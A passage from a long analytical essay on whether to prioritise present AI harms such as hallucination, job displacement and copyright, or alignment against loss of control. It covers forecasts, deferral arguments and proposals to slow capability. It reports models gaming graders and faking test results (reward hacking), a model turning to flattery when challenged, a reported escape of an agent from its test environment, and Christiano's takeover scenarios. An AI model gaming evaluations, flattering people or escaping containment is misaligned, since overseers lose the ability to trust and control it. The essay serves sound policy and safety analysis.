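As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

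| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
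| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change, and the p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. The other change is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the fall had recurred, it would have been real evidence of distraction, but the larger third experiment found a small rise. Participants in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

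The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants read the headlines in a single survey, and years of repetition might have a different effect. They also rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly, while a finance minister with a fixed budget has to choose among them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give another reason to doubt that extinction captures the public's attention. They argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, and that concern grows when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that the results support this view.

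### Budgets, laws and research posts

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, which is more than they can support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present ones. A survey of the public cannot show how a foundation divides its grants, which bills a legislature has time for or which researchers a university hires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves these institutional questions open, but cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

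Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They took the figure from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong and give no comparable total for work on present harms. They also describe a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction gained money and access. Showing that they drew attention away from present harms would also require evidence that a funder withdrew a grant or the senators dropped a bill as a result.

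In 2023 a review of indirect evidence found little sign of this. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $0.57 million over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. Ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with catastrophic dangers.

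The review also compared internet searches and found that interest in extinction from AI had no clear effect on most searches about present harms or the people who campaign against them. Copyright was an exception. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. This could matter to artists, but the evidence is weak because copyright covers much more than AI, the statistical model left out many possible influences, and searches for copyright rose overall during the period.

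*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes, partly from that review, that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. It also cites several laws on deepfakes and other fake content that California's governor signed in 2024. But all kinds of interest in AI grew rapidly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so funding for present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The evidence rules out a collapse in attention and funding, but not a smaller loss.

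More recent developments are just as hard to interpret. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is far larger than any of the earlier grants, but the foundation plans to spend much of it on protection against future attacks and epidemics. In September 2026 the American government told a court that it supported treating AI training on copyrighted works as fair use, which would mean that companies don't need permission. Artists and writers lost ground because the government sided against them, and it could have done so even if concern about future risks had distracted no one.

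### A small chance of an irreversible disaster

Even if talking about extinction does not detract from addressing present harms, people who want to prevent extinction object directly to putting it second. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. The larger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, argues along these lines.

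Loi and colleagues object that this kind of calculation can justify almost anything. If it counts everyone who might ever live, a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any violation of rights today. They hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply cancel out such violations. Richards and colleagues compare the calculation to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly cost.

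These replies rebut arguments that assume infinite stakes, but the loss of eight billion lives would be finite. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that even a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures, but deny that anyone can know whether the risk is 1%.

Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction rest on personal judgement, and they vary enormously. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of earlier ones, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen many small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the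 median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and a quarter of the specialists gave 0.12% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that governments can't rely on track records to choose which forecasters to trust about rare events. They compare two imaginary forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other is identical except that it never gives a probability below 1%. The second will greatly exaggerate the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster. Yet their scores differ so little that telling which is better with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

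Whether research to prevent extinction saves more lives than work on present harms can depend on the estimated risk of extinction. Suppose a research programme would lower that risk by one millionth of its current size. The programme would save 960 lives on average if the risk is 12%, but about ten if it is 0.12%. A hospital safety project that saves 100 lives would save fewer than the research in the first case and more in the second. The one-millionth reduction is as much a guess as the risk itself.

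*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities. It argues that numbers make people accountable for their predictions and can be used alongside other methods, such as planning for several scenarios. Bad estimates can be too low as well as too high, so uncertainty about the risk is a poor reason to assume that it is small. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, points out that a trend drawn from deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that trend would describe today's technology, not the future systems that worry people.

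Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, which would include most resilience measures. They also oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, but that claim is hard to support if nobody can estimate the risk. Their rule for choosing policies is sensible but one-sided, because it excludes anything that would be worthwhile only if the danger were serious. Research on controlling superintelligence could fail that test even if the danger were great. Someone who rejects the rule for that reason still has to show that such research would achieve something if people did it today.

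## The case for waiting for more capable systems

People who favour waiting doubt that early work achieves much, for four main reasons. Some mistakes may disappear as models improve, without anyone working on them. Companies will fix others to keep their customers. Remedies designed for today's systems go out of date. Early laws may lock in errors before anyone knows how AI affects jobs or copyright. Different people make these arguments, often about different problems.

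### Mistakes that better models may outgrow

The first argument best fits *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, explained in O'Brien's *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...* (2023) that a language model writes by predicting one word after another, and that some of its predictions will be wrong. If hallucinations are bad predictions, a model that predicts better should produce fewer of them, even if nobody has studied hallucination.

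Larger models tend to get better at many things at once. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* reports that in the mid-2010s, when the computation going into the largest models was growing tenfold every year, some of the company's staff noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter. A developer in that position could reasonably leave a particular weakness alone and see whether the next model still had it.

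Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagreed. "This isn't fixable," she told O'Brien, because language models only ever make things up and are right only by chance. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison, 2023), but he added that the result is useful most of the time. Neither view rules out improvement, and Bender accepted that developers could make models right more often. She expected the remaining errors to be more obscure and harder to notice, so harm might fall more slowly than the number of errors.

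### Forecasts that hallucination would soon end

Several prominent people predicted when this improvement would happen, and those dates have now passed. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at a university in New Delhi in June 2023, Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, asked him what he would do about hallucinated ingredients. O'Brien recorded Altman's answer.

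The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, made a forecast on the social network X. Crovitz quoted it in *AI gets accurate* and added his own prediction for 2024. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), the cognitive scientist Marcus recalls a third forecast from 2023, by LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported a former Google researcher's view that hallucination was solvable within a year.

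| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Did it come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | June 2023 | "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", when "we won't still talk about these" | The improvement is too vague to score. The last part was wrong. |
| Mustafa Suleyman | June 2023 | "largely eliminated by 2025" | No, in the ordinary sense of the words |
| Reid Hoffman | 2023 | Gone in three months, by Marcus's account | No |
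| Gordon Crovitz | For 2024 | Models would "begin to stop confabulating" | Too vague to score |
| Former Google researcher | April 2024 | Solvable within a year | Nobody had solved it a year later |

People were still talking about hallucination after Altman's two years were up. In May 2025, The Star called it AI's most persistent problem. A year later, Axios published *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

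Suleyman's forecast is harder to judge because, according to Marcus, he would count hallucination as "largely eliminated" even if a model still went wrong 20% of the time. An error rate depends on what people ask, so on that definition the forecast could be right for easy questions and wrong for hard ones. Marcus objected that nobody could accept medical information that was false one time in five, and he offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast. He also reported that Hoffman offered to bet any amount but declined when Marcus proposed $100,000.

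These forecasts are not a fair sample. People remember them partly because critics wanted to bet against them, and Altman and Suleyman were selling the products they described. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was more careful in July 2023, when he was optimistic that models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time". He may well be right, but someone who defers a problem needs to know when it will be solved. A law firm that decided not to train its staff to check citations because of Altman's 2023 answer would have planned for at most two years of risk, and would still have needed the training three years later.

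### Companies with customers to lose

Crovitz is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. He was optimistic because, he argued, AI companies earn much of their money from businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy answers, so they had "every incentive to fix the problem". He contrasted them with social media companies, which can profit from falsehoods because falsehoods keep people looking at advertisements. Shane Orlick, president of the AI writing company Jasper, was counting on companies like Google to put a lot of money and effort into the problem, because a search engine has to be accurate.

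People who worry about catastrophic risk often argue that outsiders should not spend their time on research that companies would pay for anyway, though this argument has no clear author. They say that such work changes nothing, and that a talented volunteer who does it may even save a company money that it can spend on building stronger systems faster.

Crovitz's example makes the argument look weaker. NewsGuard gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard a sample of well-known false claims, and the chatbots repeated between 80 and 98% of them. Microsoft's Copilot often did better on news because Microsoft had licensed NewsGuard's ratings and its catalogue of false claims. Crovitz had a product to sell, so this is not neutral evidence. But if he is right about Copilot, the market worked because somebody outside the AI companies had already built a remedy that Microsoft could license when customers demanded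 it, so the early work was still necessary.

Customers also want things other than accuracy. Orlick said hallucinations were "an added bonus" for Jasper's marketing clients because they suggested angles nobody had thought of. Altman told a conference in 2023 that much of the value of these systems comes from their hallucinations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*. According to Axios, developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth.

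A customer may also not discover an error until it has cost them money. In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto for his grandmother's funeral. According to Fortune, Air Canada's chatbot persuaded him to buy full-price tickets, about $590 out and $630 back, by telling him that he could later claim part of the fare back under the airline's bereavement policy. The airline then refused, saying the chatbot had been wrong, and was ordered to compensate him. That order gave other airlines a legal reason to check their chatbots. Crovitz himself said AI companies would want to avoid regulation and legal liability. The market argument is therefore strongest where courts and legislatures have already acted, so it is hard to use as a reason for them to wait.

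It also does nothing for people who are not customers. The publisher, not the illustrator, pays for the image generator, so the illustrator cannot punish the developer by switching to a competitor.

### Remedies that go out of date

Suppose the company with the erratic invoice agent writes a filter that blocks any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within a week. The next model may never book a payment twice. The filter would then only block legitimate payments, when a supplier sends two invoices for the same amount in a week.

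This argument is common and has no clear author. It resembles the argument from nearsightedness, except that here we can already see the problem, and only the solution will soon be outdated. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, applies it to alignment. The post advises people to start thinking now about ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete, rather than to stop working.

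The invoice company has the same choice. A filter written around one model's behavior may last six months. A record of every wrong payment, a set of test invoices and a way to reverse a booking would be useful with any model, and the company would need them to find out whether a new model was better. The risk of obsolescence therefore justifies spending little on patches like the filter, but it doesn't justify putting off measurement.

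Laws are harder to discard than filters. One worry about early rules on labour and copyright, again without a clear author, is that they will protect the wrong people. For instance, a legislature might require a payment for every picture used in training, but most of the money might go to large picture agencies instead of working illustrators. The agencies would then oppose any attempt to repeal the rule.

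Anthropic made a comparable argument about safety law in 2024, during debate over California's SB 1047. It asked legislators to drop enforcement that would apply before any harm had happened, because good safety practice was still a subject of original research. Its leaders had spent months on the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic had an interest in a lighter law because it would have had to obey it, but good safety practice was still hard to specify.

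The case for waiting is strongest for rules that hand out money or prescribe a method, because they create groups that will resist correcting them later. It is weak for rules for collecting information. For example, if developers keep no record of whose pictures they trained on, a legislature that waits until 2030 for better evidence may find that the evidence no longer exists.

### Research that needs something to study

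Some alignment researchers hold a more respectable version of the case for deferral. They may care most about future systems and still think that most of the useful research has to wait until those systems, or closely related ones, exist.

The clearest statement of this view is a 2023 comment, probably by Paul Christiano, on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), the researcher Richard Ngo describes the comment's main idea as "Paul's position" and cites defences and a critique of it. The commenter considered most of the safety community's work at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, which is close to the discount Ord had guessed nine years earlier. He also thought it fairly likely that he would one day conclude that really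 good safety work had begun only when researchers had systems in which they could study the risks.

Another participant in the same discussion explained that working with real systems "forces you to touch reality". Someone who theorises about deception in a hypothetical system can be wrong for years without finding out. Anthropic gave a related reason for building advanced models, saying that its capabilities work produces the models its alignment researchers study.

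That last step is the dangerous one, because it turns a reason to wait into a reason to hurry. The comment works through the trade-off. Suppose a burst of progress makes AI look one year more advanced today. It might bring catastrophic AI forward by only half a year, because later progress also depends on slow things such as making chips and training people. Researchers would then lose a year with weak systems and get back half a year with strong ones. If a year with strong systems is worth twice as much to them, they break even:

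−1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

The author thought the real numbers were less favourable than that. He judged that faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Conjecture rejected this kind of reasoning. People already gain money and prestige by advancing capabilities, it argued, so they will find plausible excuses to do it, and the case for advancing them should be overwhelming before anyone accepts it. It also argued that a small advance today compounds into a much earlier catastrophe. Its critics in the discussion were more convincing on this point, because if capability doubles every year, a discovery that doubles it today brings every later level forward by one year, and compounding does not increase that. Conjecture replied that it had meant its graph only as an illustration, and that early discoveries also attract more investment,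 which is possible, though the graph does not show it.

Researchers who agree that current models are weak stand-ins for dangerous ones still rarely conclude that they should stop their research. Some expect to do most of the important work in the short period between training the first really dangerous model and deploying it, when researchers' time will be extremely scarce. They would willingly spend months now to save days then, by building tools and learning which techniques to try first. Others fear that poor experiments will leave people confident in the wrong ideas, which could be worse than knowing nothing. Both concerns favour modest preparatory work over waiting. A related proposal, to leave much of the research to AI, depends on how far people can trust AI to do it.

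### Problems that shrink, persist and grow

The arguments for deferral are convincing only for some problems, and the difference lies mostly in what greater capability does to them.

Some problems shrink as models become more capable. An agent that misreads a smudged invoice or loses track of a long contract lacks a skill that a better model may have. Waiting is sensible if these errors do little harm. It is less clear whether waiting would fix the double booking, since that depends on whether reliability improves along with capability.

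Other problems persist because they come from developers' choices. If a company trains an image generator on illustrators' pictures without asking them, it still lacks their permission when the generator improves. If developers reward a model for pleasing its users, a more capable version may find cleverer ways to please them. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals from the Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used flattery and other persuasion techniques. Waiting for such a model to become more capable could make its errors harder to challenge.

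Problems grow with capability when the system's competence causes the harm. A model that is better at finding flaws in software is more useful to a criminal. A system that can pursue its own plans for weeks is harder to control than one that gets stuck after an hour. Waiting is a bad policy for these problems unless something else, such as better knowledge, improves faster than the danger grows.

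A problem can also shrink in each use and grow overall. Total harm is roughly

H = N × e × d

where N is the number of times people use a system, e is its error rate and d is the average damage from an error. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 50 errors. A better model gets only 0.5% wrong, so the bank lets it answer 20,000 questions, and it makes 100. The damage from each error may rise as well, because customers who seldom see a mistake stop looking for one. Anyone who expects capability to cure hallucination should therefore say whether they mean the error rate or the harm.

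### Why fixing errors can cost people their work

*Displacement is* the loss of work or income when buyers use AI output instead of a person's. It is one of the problems that grow as systems improve, because a more capable and reliable system can replace more of what people do.

Marcus dismissed fears in The Star that generative AI would eliminate white-collar jobs, because in too many of them "getting the right answer actually matters". The argument may be sound, but it applies only while the models keep getting things wrong, and each improvement that Marcus wants in the technology leaves office workers less protected.

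The protection can also end suddenly. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to process an invoice by hand and two minutes to check one that an agent has processed. At $30 an hour, a check costs $1. If an undetected error costs the company $100 on average and the agent's error rate is e, checking every invoice pays as long as

e × $100 > $1

or whenever the agent gets more than 1% of invoices wrong. At an error rate of 2%, a company with 1,000 invoices a month still pays the clerk for about 33 hours of checking, compared with 100 hours when she did everything by hand. If the rate falls to 0.5%, the expected loss per invoice is 50 cents, and the company saves money by not checking at all. An improvement in accuracy from 98 to 99.5% has removed the rest of her work on invoices.

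Unreliable AI systems could compete with illustrators and copywriters early, because a book cover cannot be wrong in the way a payment can, and an advertising agency may want invented ideas. But these workers can still lose work as systems become more reliable. For example, an illustrator who keeps a series of children's books because image generators cannot draw the same rabbit twice may lose it once they can.

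Reliable systems don't always destroy jobs on balance. Cheaper bookkeeping might let more small firms open, and some of them would hire. There is also no good case for leaving payment errors in place to protect jobs, since the errors harm suppliers and the clerks who fix them could do something more useful. But funding reliability research may displace workers sooner, and funders should expect to face that problem.

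Expecting rapid progress on hallucinations is a reason to defer work on them, but not to defer work on job losses. If AI companies can reduce hallucinations so far within two years that people stop talking about them, as Altman expected in 2023, there is little need for anyone else to work on them now. But employers could then do without many people whose jobs consist of getting the right answer, and a legislature that wants to help those people would have only the same two years to do it.

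## The case for starting now on the alignment of future systems

Researchers who would start now on aligning future systems agree that many problems can wait until models improve. They think this one cannot, and their argument has four premises:

1. If people lose control of a system much more capable than they are, they may never regain it.
2. Preventing this may take research with many successive steps, which could last years however many people join in.
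3. Few people do this research compared with the number who make AI more capable.
4. A dangerous system may behave well until nobody can stop it, so people cannot count on a warning.

The case for starting the research before dangerous systems exist depends mostly on the research taking a long time and on the lack of a clear warning. Irreversibility alone would not justify starting early, because people could safely wait if they could count on a clear warning and a quick solution.

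### From Soares to Christiano

Nate Soares made an early version of this case in 2015, when he directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first AI safety organisations. Soares observed that people use the same mental abilities to do chemistry, economics and software engineering, and he expected AI to become far better than people at all of them. Such systems would have much more influence over the future than humans do. He thought they would do harm by default if researchers made them better at science but neglected safety.

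MIRI admitted that people who start earlier are more likely to work on the wrong thing. It answered, in part, that starting too late would be much worse than starting too early. That is true but incomplete, because someone who spends ten years on the wrong problem also has no solution when the dangerous system arrives.

A better argument from MIRI is that progress may be fastest just before systems become dangerous, because AI that can do science can also do AI research, and investors put in more money as AI improves. Suppose a foundation plans a four-year research programme and expects five years between the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones. If AI develops twice as fast as expected, the foundation will have only two and a half years, so waiting for better information could leave too little time to use it.

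Christiano now expects this kind of acceleration (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual Toronto series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), and at about 10% for the next year alone (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

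These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and other forecasters expect much slower progress. But Christiano also explained why a dangerous system might look safe. According to Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, developers reward models for high scores, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to satisfy its graders may therefore do well on a safety test without being safe.

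The lectures are consistent with the 2023 comment, probably by Christiano, that favoured work done close to a catastrophe. Someone who values late work has good reason to work hard once the catastrophe may be a year away. For people who share his forecast, the better systems are already here, so much of the old dispute over whether to start now or wait for them has disappeared.

The premise that few people work on alignment has weakened more since 2015 than any other in the argument. The leading AI companies now have alignment teams, and funders have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem, so an extra hour of work probably adds less than it did then. It is still plausible that few people work on alignment compared with capability research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since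 about the summer, and that efforts to prevent its risks needed time to keep up.

### Why unreliability can seem less urgent

People who hold this position often give present unreliability lower priority because companies already have commercial reasons to fix it. They do not expect customer pressure to prevent a loss of control in the same way, because customers have not yet had a superintelligent system to reject and could not reject one after a takeover.

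But companies have commercial reasons to do some alignment research too. Customers will notice an agent that deletes the payments it cannot match. They also dislike *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by faking a test result. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Anyone who would leave hallucinations to the companies should therefore also leave them much of today's alignment work and concentrate on failures that customers cannot see.

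The commercial argument does not work for displaced workers. If an agent replaces a clerk who spends 100 hours a month on invoices at $30 an hour, the employer saves up to $3,000 a month, and the developer can charge for part of that saving. Both gain, and the clerk has no say in the deal. Amodei himself lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks, along with losing control of it, and accepts that commercial competition can make these risks worse.

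Anyone who would postpone work on job displacement therefore needs a different reason. An alignment researcher can fairly say that economists and trade unions know more about lost jobs. That is a good reason for the researcher to stay in their own field, but it gives a legislature no reason to wait.

### Endgame safety

Some alignment research has to wait, however early people start. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) calls work "endgame safety" if people do it in the last moments before, or even after, someone is running AGI that could get irreversibly out of control. For example, nobody can check each line of an AGI's code for bugs before it is written. Byrnes believes that everyone accepts the need for this work, but he objects to two conclusions that people draw from it.

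If developers hurry to the endgame so that the important research can begin, researchers will have less total time for alignment work. Byrnes compares this to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for several years and then waking them up. Suppose the endgame will last a year. If it starts in 2033 instead of 2028, researchers still have that year, plus five more years of ordinary research before it.

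This argument is sound if the endgame is equally long and equally safe whenever it starts, but some of Byrnes's critics doubt that it is. They think that if AGI arrives early, there will be fewer spare chips to run it on, so it will improve more slowly and leave more time to respond. Byrnes replies that the world probably has more than enough chips already, and that it is very hard to guess which shortage will slow AI down.

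Another participant worried about which companies would be in the lead. If three companies have the best models and one of them concentrates on safety, perhaps a third of the research that AI systems do will be about alignment. If five more companies that care little about safety catch up within two years, the share falls to an eighth.

Hurrying would therefore make sense if it improved the endgame by more than the lost years were worth. The 2023 commenter on Conjecture's post made a similar calculation and thought the trade was bad. Critics told Byrnes that hardly anyone wants to hurry for the crude reason he attacked, and he added a more careful version of their view to his post.

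Byrnes also rejects the conclusion that funders should move money from today's research to the endgame, when researchers will know more. He accepts that they will know more but expects them to be very short of time, because a less careful developer may launch AGI first. Hiring more people will only partly help, because new recruits need training and complicated tools take time to build and test. Even with a deceptive system to study, researchers may not know how to correct it, and a quick fix might only make it better at hiding the deception. They might even discover that the whole approach to building AGI is wrong when there is no time left to start again.

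Byrnes also expects unfamiliar ideas to take years to win general acceptance. He mentions evolution and plate tectonics, where some opponents never changed their minds and a new generation had to replace them. This seems less important than his other points, since a company can adopt a safety method before the whole field agrees. The need to choose a safe approach early is more serious. A developer can act on a hint that one design is safer while several are still possible, but near the end of a race, a safer design that is years behind will probably never catch up.

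Byrnes admitted that the endgame might already have begun, though he doubted it in 2023. If Christiano is right about the next year, it probably has begun. Nobody can start earlier now, so the only way to get more time for research is to slow capability development.

### Slowing capability

The leading companies have begun to propose this themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor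 what models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

n is the number of words in a text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one quarter, its perplexity falls to 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a week earlier, even though they showed competitors where the company stood. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred this measure to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

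Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which they reward the model for good results. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That would be especially awkward if Christiano is right to fear that models trained for high scores learn to trick their graders.

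Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among models that anyone can download and that have the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's capability index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so gains that now take two years would take up to four. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those companies, especially once a limit has given them a reason to look for other ways to improve.

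OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, described the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". His criticism is fair for now, because the first limit cannot delay anything until it has a number.

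Anthropic has announced two measurable delays. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei called the waiting period a "first small step". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI companies to someone who is driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and needs to stop. He likened Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

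If Anthropic is six model generations away from superintelligence, the waiting periods will add up to 84 days. In the earlier example of a four-stage research programme, the researchers were six months short, so 84 days would give them less than half the extra time they needed. The real gain would be smaller still, because Anthropic could continue its capability research with older models while it waited.

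The delay needed depends mainly on how long alignment will take. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects it will take many years to make the risk very small. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement to go slowly. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secret. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal the technology, and a company that saw its own models going wrong could no longer slow things down. Soares now goes further than any of them, calling with his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky for a global ban on advanced AI.

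A slowdown also has to leave safety researchers with something to study. Their work depends largely on access to frontier technology, according to *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety that uses Anthropic's scale of risk levels. A delay between training a model and using it to build the next one works well because researchers can study the new model in the meantime.

### What a delay costs

Around 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. In his simplest model, people can launch it immediately or never. Without it they live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, they live another 1,400 years, because everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability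 p, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever p is below about 97%. This startling result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In Bostrom's main model, people can delay a launch while safety research reduces the risk of disaster. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. About 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. The first year is worth the wait because it lowers the risk by five percentage points. By the time the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year would lower it by only 1.9 points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have survived a launch. Waiting longer would therefore lead to slightly more deaths than it prevents.

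Many people would be horrified by a 19% chance of killing everyone, but in the model, more effective safety research reduces both the risk at launch and the wait before it. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be only 3.9 years, and the remaining risk would be about 3%.

The paper leaves out future generations. Someone who counts them would probably accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a delay would only postpone most of them. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds matter morally and whether we live in a simulation. He thinks they are important but hard to analyse.

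For many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so that researchers have a real system to study. Byrnes expects that to be the hardest time to stop, because many powerful groups will see that they could reach AGI themselves. A single company can stop for a while. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and said publicly that this had a "real competitive cost". It would be much harder to keep rival companies and governments from overtaking a developer that pauses. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

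### Research on systems nobody built

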